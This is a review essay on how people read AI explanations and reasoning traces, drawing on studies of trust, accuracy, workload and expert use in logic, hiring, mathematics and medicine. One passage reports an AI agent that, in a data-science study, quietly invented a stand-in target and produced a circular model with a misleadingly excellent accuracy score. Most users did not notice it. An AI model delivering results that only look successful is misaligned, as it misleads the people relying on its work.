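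People who can understand technical detail may still prefer less technical explanations. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), 22 people with high self-rated expertise in machine learning and 84 with little or none compared explanations of a robot's actions. Both groups preferred explanations based on probabilities to technical ones, though the non-experts did so much more strongly.

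Expertise does not guarantee a correct reading either. Ma's survey cites research in which machine-learning experts struggled to interpret technical explanations without help. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, the mere presence of explanations made data scientists overconfident, and they wrongly concluded that a model was ready for deployment. Ehsan and colleagues found that students put faith in numbers, and they think the same faith could explain why data scientists trust SHAP charts too much.

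Experience with numbers may help people check a figure when they know what it measures, but it may also make them assume that they could check it if they needed to. A developer who assumes this may never look for a label saying what the figure measures. This can do more harm than a novice's misplaced trust, because a novice might accept one bad recommendation, while a developer might release a faulty model to thousands of people.

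## What does reading a full reasoning trace cost, and does it help?

The best-known AI assistants don't show their full reasoning traces. As of May 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic displayed what seemed to be summaries instead, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. ChatGPT usually puts its summary behind a drop-down, as Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Too Much?*. Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show the full text, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

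Palod and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. Because x² cos x has the same value at x and −x, the answer equals the integral of x² cos x from 0 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2. The full trace contains this shortcut, two derivations of it, the whole calculation, a comparison with the multiple-choice options and a passage about how to format the answer. A summary by GPT-4o-mini is a small fraction of the length. It includes the shortcut and the result but replaces the calculation with the phrase "After performing the necessary calculations". A reader who suspects an arithmetic mistake could find it in the trace but not in the summary.

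The argument for showing full traces is that readers will do this kind of checking. Several recent experiments tested whether they do.

### Lower scores that people didn't notice

Fernandes and colleagues asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw each answer with a summary of the chatbot's reasoning. The third saw the full trace, followed by a button that revealed the answer. The researchers chose five problems that the AI got right and five that it got wrong, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored 5.

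| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

People who saw the full trace did significantly worse than those who saw a summary or only the answer, and the summary made no significant difference. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that either kind of trace would improve scores. People who saw only the answer beat the AI by 1.18 problems, while those with the full trace beat it by 0.46. With the full trace, people's own judgement added about 60% less.

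One possible reason is that people with the full trace copied the AI more. In written comments, 35% of them described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's. These differences fit this explanation but are small enough to be due to chance.

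People overestimated their scores most when they saw the full trace. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, but the full-trace group had solved fewer than the others, so its members did not notice that they were doing worse. Participants had some reason to estimate carefully, since the researchers had promised a 40 pence bonus for an accurate estimate.

People's confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On a 100-point scale, they were only about five to seven points more confident when right than when wrong, and neither the summary nor the full trace significantly changed that gap. People who reported planning and checking their thinking more carefully overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

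Both kinds of trace made people trust the AI more and find it more interesting to use. People who enjoyed the interaction more also tended to overestimate their scores more, and trust no longer predicted overestimation once the researchers accounted for enjoyment. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistook a pleasant, fluent exchange for a sign that they were doing well. But people may also enjoy themselves more because they believe they are doing well.

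The experiment offers little evidence about expertise. Only 39 participants had taken the LSAT before, and they scored slightly lower than the rest (5.56 compared with 5.95), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Was the length of the trace to blame?

The full-trace group also used a different model. GPT-5 wrote the answers and summaries for the other groups, but its full traces aren't public, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b instead. They kept only problems on which the two models did equally well. However, participants could also ask follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have answered those less well. Its arguments for wrong answers may also have been written in a more convincing style.

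The other difference is the button, which Fernandes and colleagues argue gave people a chance to think before they saw the AI's answer. Without it, they argue, the full trace might have done even more harm. This is plausible but untested. Someone who has just worked through a long argument may already have adopted its conclusion by the time the button appears, or may misread the argument and never press the button.

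Comparing the summary with the answer alone avoids both problems, since GPT-5 produced the text for both groups and neither group had a button. It shows that a summary can raise trust without improving scores. The lower scores in the full-trace group are harder to interpret, because the trace's length, the model that wrote it and the delayed answer could each have contributed.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, varied how much reasoning participants saw from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 752 participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, once before and once after seeing the AI's recommendation. Some saw no reasoning, some saw an extensive version with three lines of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and some saw a brief version with only the first.

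For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI had the same two ratings, one for education and one for experience. For the last 20, people also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI didn't have this rating.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
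| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Seeing the AI's reasoning made people agree with it more, even when they had important information that the AI lacked. The length of the reasoning made no significant difference to agreement. This is evidence against length alone explaining the low scores with full traces in the LSAT experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because the extensive version was a tidied account of the model's reasoning, and a raw trace would have been longer and messier.

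The extra rating resembles knowledge of a particular problem, such as the junior doctor's memory of an unrecorded allergy. An expert who reads a well-argued recommendation may give too little weight to a fact that the argument leaves out. But the last row of the table somewhat overstates this effect. Chen, Gao and Liang found that reasoning slightly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, so the groups that saw reasoning had less room to gain later.

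### Is a full trace harder work?

People in the LSAT experiment reported about the same workload whether or not they saw a trace. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found a large difference in workload between reasoning formats. Their participants read five questions about which events happened at the same time, along with the AI's answers and reasoning, and then rated the reasoning. A separate group of 25 people saw each format.

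| | Raw DeepSeek R1 trace | Summary of the trace | Post-hoc explanation | Short trace built by an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understood the reasoning" (1 to 5) | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The algorithm built its traces from just the facts that answered the question. Bhambri and colleagues tested only the difference between these traces and the raw ones, and it was significant for mental demand, effort and frustration. The ratings for the raw traces differed from those for the summaries by about as much, so that difference is probably real too.

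The two results can both be right because the experiments gave people different tasks. Bhambri and colleagues' participants only had to read and rate the reasoning, so a long, rambling trace made the task harder. Fernandes and colleagues' participants had to solve a logic problem, which took effort with or without a trace. They could skim the trace or let it replace their own thinking. If reading took more effort and solving took less, the total effort could stay the same.

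Their comments suggest this happened to some of them. About 10% of the full-trace group described the trace as a burden, and one complained that the responses were "so incredibly long". Another asked the AI to make its reasoning shorter and "dumb it down". A third of the group mostly accepted the AI's answers.

The studies also differ in their comparisons, measures and questions. Bhambri and colleagues compared a raw trace with shorter texts, and used three parts of the NASA-TLX that a confusing text is likely to affect. Fernandes and colleagues compared traces with no text at all, and used the overall score, which also covers physical demand and time pressure. The questions about dates were much easier than LSAT problems, and a long trace may feel more burdensome when a sentence or two would have given the reader the answer.

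An unchanged workload score is therefore weak evidence that a trace does no harm. Cognitive load theory explains why an overloaded reader might perform badly, but a reader who has given up on the problem can also perform badly, and may report a lower workload.

### What is false trust?

In the LSAT experiment, people had to find the right answer themselves. Palod and colleagues studied the simpler decision of whether to accept an AI's answer. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem without it. So they gave high school graduates, who knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, problems from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

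Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, of which four were right and four were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of five groups had 25 people and saw one of the following:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct
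- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that model argued both for and against it

Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This differs from overreliance, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Suppose someone sees four right answers and four wrong ones, and accepts all the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Two of the six accepted answers are wrong, so false trust is 33%, while overreliance is 50%. Someone who accepts one right answer and one wrong one from the same eight has higher false trust (50%) but lower overreliance (25%).

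False trust also depends on how accurate the AI is. If people accept 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, false trust is about 42% when the AI is right half the time and about 7% when it is right 90% of the time. People behave the same way in both cases, so comparisons of false trust make sense only between systems of similar accuracy.

### Do the results show more false trust?

Palod and colleagues report figures that do not match their conclusions. They conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust and make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

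| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |

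False trust was higher among people who saw only the answer than among people who saw any kind of explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high rate to these participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have had equally limited knowledge.

With the full trace, people accepted many more right answers but about the same number of wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. The difference between the two acceptance rates measures how well people told the two apart, and on this measure the full trace did as well as the two-sided explanation.

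These results are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgements, half of them on right answers. If all the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about ±13 points on the 14.6-point rise in right answers accepted with the full trace, and about ±10 points on the 6.6-point rise in correct judgements, so the second rise could be due to chance. The true margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements. The experiment is too small to show that full traces help, but it doesn't support the claim that they increase false trust.

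The results also look less at odds with the LSAT experiment given how people did without a trace. LSAT participants who saw only the AI's answer did better than the AI, so following its reasoning could make them less accurate. Palod and colleagues' participants were right only 53.8% of the time without a trace, barely above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A trace might then help people who have no better way to judge an answer and harm those who do.

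### Did familiar problems need less explanation?

Palod and colleagues asked people before each answer whether they knew how to solve the problem, which allows a partial test of this idea. The table shows how often people in each category judged the AI's answer correctly.

| | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
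| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who couldn't solve a problem judged the answer most accurately with the full trace and least accurately with no explanation. People who thought they knew the solution did worse with the full trace than with the answer alone. This pattern contradicts the design rule and resembles the expertise reversal effect.

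However, the groups behind these percentages are small. A figure of 63.6% matches 7 correct judgements out of 11, or 14 out of 22. With 22 judgements in that group and 30 in the answer-only group, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about ±25 points, larger than the difference itself. The bottom row probably covers more judgements, but even with 100 in each group, the full trace's 12-point advantage would have a margin of error of about ±14 points.

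The categories also describe how people felt about one problem, not whether they were novices or experts. The same person could know the answer to one problem and be lost on the next. People who said they knew the answer had to give it before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them from its influence. The 80% in the top left of the table therefore doesn't separate the effect of knowing the answer from any effect of committing to one first.

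The results still give a reason to doubt that a full trace is always too much for a novice. But these participants had studied the subjects at school, so they knew the vocabulary. Someone who had never learned what an integral is might get nothing from the trace, and the experiment deliberately excluded such people.

### Arguments on both sides

A *two-sided explanation* gives people reasons both to accept an answer and to reject it. Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, in which a referee lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. In their experiment, people given two-sided explanations accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as with the answer alone, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

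Some of the arguments against an answer only described possible mistakes. R1's answer to the integral was correct, and the model that wrote the explanation couldn't point to an error in it. It instead listed mistakes someone might have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step, which would turn π²/4 − 2 into π²/4 + 2. This gives readers who can do the calculation a hint about which step to check, but other readers learn only that something could have gone wrong, which is true of any answer.

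That may be why people who said they knew the answer seemed to do badly with two-sided explanations, and were right only 61.5% of the time. A list of possible mistakes could make someone doubt a solution they had worked out correctly. But this was one of the smallest groups in the experiment, so the low figure may be due to chance.

Two-sided explanations and full traces led to the same number of correct judgements, so the choice between them depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm its errors do. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates and the AI were right 90% of the time, about 72 of every 100 judgements would be correct with the full trace and 66 with the two-sided explanation. Per 100 answers, the two-sided explanation would prevent less than one wrong acceptance but make people reject six to seven more right answers. It would be better than the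 full trace only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could well be true for a drug dose, but it would not be for a film recommendation.

Users might not choose either of these explanations. Participants found the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, even though the model that wrote it hadn't produced the answer. The figures were 72.4% for the two-sided explanation, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for the full trace.

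These ratings may partly reflect whether people believed the answer. When people called the full trace helpful, they had accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. People rated the trace after deciding whether to accept the answer, so someone who had just rejected it might call the trace unhelpful for that reason. A confusing trace could also be a useful warning, if the model's reasoning is harder to follow when it has gone wrong.

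### Does the trace reflect how the model got its answer?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that even a full written trace doesn't always represent the computation behind an answer, and that researchers who use traces as evidence should test whether they do. One test is to change a step in the trace and see whether the answer changes. If it reliably does, the step probably mattered. Otherwise, the model may not have relied on it. Bhambri and colleagues offer related evidence that reasoning can be useful to a model without being clear to people. They trained four small models on different kinds of trace, and three of them answered most accurately after training on the raw R1 traces, which human readers had found the hardest to follow. As with post-hoc explanations, how much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. A valid derivation of π²/4 − 2 shows that the answer is right whether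 or not the model relied on it, but a sensible argument for rejecting a loan doesn't rule out that the model rejected it because of the applicant's address.

### Can a better layout make traces easier to check?

Raw traces that are hard to follow can be reorganised. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a language model write its solutions as self-contained steps. Each step had a goal, the facts it relied on and a partial result, and users could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. The design drew on cognitive load theory and was meant to let people check one step at a time without remembering the rest.

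In an experiment, 80 people checked the model's solutions to four school-level word problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. If participants spotted a mistake, they could describe it and the model would try again. Thirty-seven participants used the new format, and 43 used ordinary step-by-step text.

| | New format | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
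| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

People rated the new format as significantly easier to use and more useful, but they were no better at judging the solutions. The last two rows favour the ordinary text, though both differences could be due to chance. The final row includes only people who recognised at least one mistake (13 of 37 with the new format and 24 of 43 with ordinary text). The difference in those counts could also be due to chance, but it is worrying because the new format is meant to help people find mistakes.

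Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits. Each step has to repeat its context to make sense on its own, so the model's output was about three times as long as ordinary text, although some of that was hidden markup. Not having to remember earlier steps may not help readers much if they have to read the repeated context instead. The experiment didn't measure workload, so it can't show whether the format reduced the load on readers as intended.

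People can also prefer a format that makes mistakes harder to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited from university classes. GPT-5 wrote all the solutions, and the researchers inserted a single mistake into some of them. The table shows the plain format and two that are more structured.

| | Chose it as their favourite | Saw a mistake in a correct solution | Found the step with the mistake |
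|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The most popular format had a plan at the top, but people were much worse at finding mistakes in it than in plain reasoning. Perhaps a sensible plan makes the steps below it look sound. In both structured formats, people also saw more mistakes that weren't there.

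The false alarms involve very few people. Each participant judged each format for mistakes only once, and 7.7% would be 2 people out of 26, while 20.8% would be 5 out of 24. The difference in finding mistakes is too large to dismiss for the same reason. However, participants saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have spotted a mistake in one version by remembering another.

Participants' opinions were not entirely wrong. They rated plain reasoning as the easiest to understand, and more of them chose it than any other format as the best for detecting errors. They may have chosen their overall favourite because it looked the most organised. A designer who wants people to catch mistakes could learn more by planting a few and counting the ones people find than by asking which format they prefer.

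## Do experts want the detailed reasoning, and do they use it?

Giving experts detailed reasoning makes sense only if they read it and do better work as a result. The evidence so far is mixed. Senior insolvency professionals opened more explanations of a system's recommendations than their juniors did, but those explanations combined reasons with steps. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they already knew an answer seemed to judge it less well after reading the full trace. Newer studies have asked experts which details they want, recorded what they look at, and tested how well they understand the result.

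### Which details do experts want?

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, worked with Consensus, a program that uses formal logic to detect events such as illegal fishing. Consensus can record every step of its reasoning. The full record suits an engineer who is debugging the program, but Blom and colleagues expected other users to find it hard to interpret, so they wrote three rules for shortening it. A made-up trace shows what the rules do:

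1. A user reported that the *Sea Witch* had its nets out in Heron Bay.
2. Therefore, the *Sea Witch* had its nets out in Heron Bay.
3. Heron Bay is a marine reserve.
4. Any vessel with its nets out in a marine reserve is fishing illegally.
5. Therefore, the *Sea Witch* was fishing illegally.

| Rule | What it removes | Line removed here |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten Logic | Restatements, and steps that only join facts together | 2 |
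| Flatten Rules | The general rule that connects the facts to the conclusion | 4 |
| Filter Knowledge | Background facts | 3 |

Applying all three leaves only the report and the conclusion. Flatten Rules removes line 4, which is the warrant in Toulmin's terms, so the trace loses its justification.

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people online and analysed the ratings of 111. Each person saw pairs of explanations side by side, one shorter than the other, and rated how understandable, detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy each was. The longer explanation usually got higher ratings. But when the shorter one left out only restatements and joining steps, the ratings didn't differ significantly, and 65% of people said the full trace added nothing helpful.

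Opinions varied on whether explanations should include background facts. One explanation of a heatwave included the fact that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25, which people considered obvious. But some wanted the humidity level when the program left it out of an explanation of thunderstorm asthma. Most said the general rules were helpful because they showed how the facts fitted together.

Five people with a defence background then rated the explanations of illegal activity at sea. They also tended to rate the longer version a little higher and had the same complaints. One objected that the full trace "repeated several facts, or made only trivial inference steps". All five thought the program should avoid repeating itself, stating common knowledge and explaining every logical step.

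An expert has a good reason to dislike line 2 of the example. As long as the program works, line 2 can't be wrong unless line 1 is, so someone looking for a mistake learns nothing from it. Line 4 could be wrong, or could define illegal fishing in an unexpected way. One of the five experts found this kind of line useful because it showed that the program's definition of illegal fishing didn't require any fish. Most of the others used the general rules to confirm what they already believed.

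These experts therefore wanted more than a bare conclusion, but the parts they valued were justifications and definitions, which would go to novices under the design rule. Five people are too few to establish a general preference, and they didn't necessarily work in the maritime field. Seeing two versions together may also have made the shorter one look incomplete. The study measured only opinions, so it can't show whether the longer explanations would have helped anyone decide whether to send out a patrol boat.

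### Do people with more knowledge prefer longer proofs?

Researchers in Dresden and Saarbrücken have tested explanations in description logics, which are formal languages for stating how categories are related. Medical vocabularies use these languages, and their statements can imply surprising things, such as that amputating a finger is also amputating the whole hand.

In this field, a "justification" is a minimal set of axioms, the statements a system takes as given, from which the conclusion follows. Suppose a database contains three statements: every club has a member, every member of a club is both under 18 and over 65, and nobody is both. These statements are the justification for concluding that there are no clubs. A proof adds the intermediate step that every club has a member who is both under 18 and over 65. Unlike a justification in the expert-systems sense, which gives the reason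 for a step, a logician's justification leaves the reader to work out how the statements combine.

Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues first studied 16 university students with basic training in logic (*In the Head of the Beholder*). The students read four proofs about medical topics: a long text, a short text, a long tree diagram and a short tree diagram. The short versions merged or omitted easy steps. Students rated the short proofs as easier than the long ones in both formats.

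The researchers had also predicted that students with less experience of logic would find a long text easier than a short diagram, and that students with more experience would find a long diagram easier than a long text. The results supported neither prediction. However, the experiment had only 16 students, all of whom had studied some logic, so it could have missed a real effect of experience.

At the end, the students ranked the four formats by ease, with 1 as the easiest. They put the short text clearly ahead of the long one, but the two diagrams had similar median ranks of 1.5 and 2. Perhaps length matters less in a diagram because readers can skip a branch they already understand.

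In a later experiment with 173 people, those who did well on a general reasoning test preferred diagrams to text, but they didn't answer questions about the proofs any better with diagrams. The questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference, since the average score was only 2.4 out of 12.

*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who know a subject need to see less of a proof. The study used two invented subjects, one about magical artefacts and one from science fiction, so that nobody could know them already. Each of 95 people watched a video that explained about half the steps of one proof, and got no preparation for the other. The proofs started collapsed, and people clicked to open the steps they needed.

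The video did not significantly change how many steps people opened, how long they took or how difficult they found the task. The researchers then repeated the study with seven people who knew some logic. They tended to rate the task as "slightly easy" after the video and "slightly difficult" without it. This is the only sign in the study that prior knowledge made a proof easier, and the group was too small for a statistical test.

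Interviews with the seven suggest why people opened so much. Some weren't sure they could trust what they had learned from the video, so they checked the whole proof. People also had conflicting instructions, to open only the steps they needed but then answer questions about the proof. Some could answer enough of those questions from the wording alone. The number of clicks is therefore a poor measure of how much explanation they needed. A short video is also a weak substitute for years of work in a field, and a real expert might be more willing to skip a familiar step.

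### Do doctors have time for a trace?

Doctors in a clinic may not have time to read detailed reasoning, even if they would like to. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. Their doctors received the conversation and a summary that included a list of possible diagnoses, but not AMIE's reasoning traces. The researchers withheld the traces largely because they were too long to read before seeing a patient.

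In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors reported that they hadn't had a chance to look at the conversation or even the shorter summary. This was partly because research staff emailed the documents instead of adding them to the patient's electronic record. When doctors had read the documents, they found them helpful for preparing in 75% of cases.

When the researchers analysed the traces, they found that AMIE became more confident as a conversation went on, but its confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that giving doctors the traces would be unlikely to improve their diagnoses.

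That conclusion is plausible but untested, since no doctor in the trial saw a trace. The result is a good reason for doctors to ignore AMIE's confidence, but a trace might still help them find a factual mistake, such as a misread symptom. They may not need a trace for this, though. When AMIE told one patient that a past operation was still to come, the supervising physician caught the error in the conversation itself.

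### What do doctors look for when they read one?

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to review 315 cases, drawn mainly from medical exams and textbooks. They compared two reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3 model, one produced with access to tools such as literature search and image analysis, and one without.

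The physicians preferred the trace with tools in 84% of cases. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, a standard first treatment. With tools, it first considered adenosine, then found in a search that the drug wasn't safe for people with asthma and recommended verapamil instead. A physician can check both the reason for the change and the guideline it came from.

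The table shows the main reason the researchers identified for each verdict on the trace with tools.

| Preferred (265 cases) | | Rejected (50 cases) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited literature or guidelines | 119 | Went in circles or overthought | 21 |
| Pointed to the relevant part of an image | 69 | Misapplied evidence it had found | 15 |
| Corrected itself | 66 | Image and text didn't match | 10 |
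| Used a clinical calculator | 11 | Left a conflict between tools unresolved | 4 |

The physicians valued evidence they could check. The circular traces contained plenty of detail, but much of it was repeated searching and self-criticism that didn't advance the diagnosis. The physicians found these traces unreliable and slow to read. Blom and colleagues' experts had a similar complaint.

The physicians also ranked the final answers of three models. They ranked the tool-using model first in 49 of the 205 cases it got wrong (23.9%), which Yan and colleagues count as overreliance. This figure is hard to interpret because the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong. They ranked the same model first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right, so they could often recognise a good answer. But the study had no group that judged the answers without traces, so it can't show whether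 the traces helped. It also doesn't show whether physicians would choose to read traces at work, because reading them was the task.

### Do senior clinicians check more?

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, recorded what clinicians chose to look at in AICare, a system that estimates the risk of death for kidney patients and the risk of preterm birth in pregnancy. AICare displays a chart of the patient's risk over time, a list of the factors behind the latest estimate and a short written summary. Clinicians can use these to examine the data behind a prediction, though none of them is a reasoning trace.

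Sixteen clinicians assessed five cases with AICare and five without it. The researchers had usable screen recordings for 12 of the clinicians, and analysed accuracy for the eight from one hospital.

| | Senior clinicians | Junior clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Paged through the list of risk factors (average count) | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Inspected points on the risk chart (average count) | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Compared past trends with current status (average count) | 1.7 | 0.4 |
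| Usefulness of the features (0 to 100) | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| Correct without AICare | 56% | 73% |
| Correct with AICare | 80% | 60% |

The senior clinicians examined the data significantly more than the juniors. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as seniors testing the system's logic against their own, while juniors used its display to organise their thinking. Interviews give this some support, but several clinicians called the risk chart messy or overwhelming, so some of the extra inspection may have been an effort to read it.

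Seniors used the detail more but rated the features less useful, though the difference in ratings could be due to chance. A designer who relied on the ratings might give the detail to the wrong group.

The accuracy results are only weak evidence for the design rule, although seniors improved with AICare and juniors got worse. The five seniors went from 14 correct assessments out of 25 to 20, and the three juniors went from 11 out of 15 to 9. Neither change was statistically significant.

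The comparison of behaviour also depends on the same three juniors. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as people with five years' experience or less, but only one clinician at that hospital fits the definition. The other two may have counted as juniors because they were nurses. If so, the recordings partly compare doctors with nurses, and nurses' work may give them less reason to question a prediction.

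### Experts who didn't look

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understood work an AI agent had done for them. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, and they thought aloud as they worked. The researchers classed eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' self-reported experience and confidence in data science.

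The trap in the task was that the data didn't include who had left, as the instructions mentioned. Left to itself, the agent made up a substitute from some of the data and then used the same data to predict it. For example, it might label people who work short hours as likely to leave, and then find that short hours predict leaving. Such a model gets an excellent accuracy score but doesn't help predict who will leave.

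Afterwards, the researchers asked people what their model predicted, what information it used and whether it had this flaw. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which information their model used, compared with one of ten novices. With groups this small, the margin of error on the 29-point gap is nearly ±40 points, so the averages alone don't show that experts understood more.

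Some experts had the highest scores in the study, but three of the eight scored zero. One expert with low understanding, a data scientist with more than ten years' experience, handed the work to three AI subagents and chose not to read their intermediate reasoning. He ran out of time before he could review the result. He said he usually worked this way, and added, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code".

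Fifteen people finished a model, and 11 of the models had the circular flaw. The 11 people who made those models, including four experts, did not notice it. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

The four people who directed the method themselves and reviewed the agent's work critically were all experts. This took time, so their reports were only 16% complete on average, compared with 79% for people who skimmed the results. The company's original hiring task allowed several days, so the gap might be much smaller in ordinary work. It is unclear how much of the experts' understanding came from reading the agent's output and how much from making the decisions themselves.

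Reading closely wasn't enough for novices. Two designers read much of the agent's output, one of them line by line, and still produced weak analyses. One said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". In a later exercise without AI, participants reviewed a report that discussed what a negative correlation would mean, even though the correlation it gave was −0.005, which is practically zero. None of the experts or novices noticed the mismatch.

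### When does detail help an expert?

A surprising answer gives an expert something specific to look for. A doctor who expects adenosine and sees verapamil needs the sentence about asthma and the guideline behind it, but has little use for the rest of the search. Experts can only check this way if they notice the surprise. A near-perfect score from data that didn't record who had left should have looked suspicious to a data scientist, but none of the four experts who built a flawed model noticed the problem. A reasoning trace wouldn't have helped them unless something had prompted them to open it.

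Experts who are debugging need far more of the trace, including steps that other experts would call trivial. If Consensus copied a ship's name incorrectly, the mistake would appear in line 2 of the *Sea Witch* example, a line that Flatten Logic removes. But a complete record is useful only to someone who can find the relevant parts. One of the data scientists who avoided the circular flaw said he found it difficult to go back through work the AI had built, but would have known immediately where to look if he had explored the data himself. Another participant preferred the agent to work one step at a time because a large amount of code all at once was hard to understand and harder to fix.

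Being responsible for the result is another reason to read the details. A designer in the same study said he wouldn't let an AI do a vaguely defined task in one go if he had to present the result to senior managers and answer for it. But people who are responsible for a result can still lack the time to read, as the doctors in the AMIE trial did even with a summary.

The same expert may also want different amounts of detail at different times. One data scientist said he now just looks at summaries instead of code in his daily work. When a dataset is unfamiliar, he starts by doing more of the work by hand, as he did in the experiment.

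## How can one chain of reasoning be shown at several levels of detail?

The same expert may want a summary of one answer and every reasoning step behind the next. A system can store one chain of reasoning and shorten it to suit the reader, which is simpler than storing a separate explanation for each occasion.

MYCIN could vary the level of detail in a limited way. A user who added a number to the WHY command got a summary that combined several rules. Wallis and Shortliffe found that people seldom used this feature because they had to specify the level of detail themselves. The two researchers thought a program should determine when a summary was appropriate.

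### Choosing steps by complexity and importance

Their 1982 prototype stores medical knowledge as a network of concepts connected by rules. The builders gave every concept two scores: *complexity*, which reflects how much expertise a reader needs to understand it, and *importance*, which reflects how much it matters to the explanation. The scores can differ widely. Biochemical details are complex but matter little for understanding hormone disorders, while equally complex details are essential for understanding diseases that affect how the body stores sugar.

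Wallis and Shortliffe's main example is a chain that explains how hyperparathyroidism, a condition in which glands in the neck are overactive, causes kidney stones. The last column of the table shows the builders' certainty factor for the rule leading to the next concept, where 1 means complete certainty.

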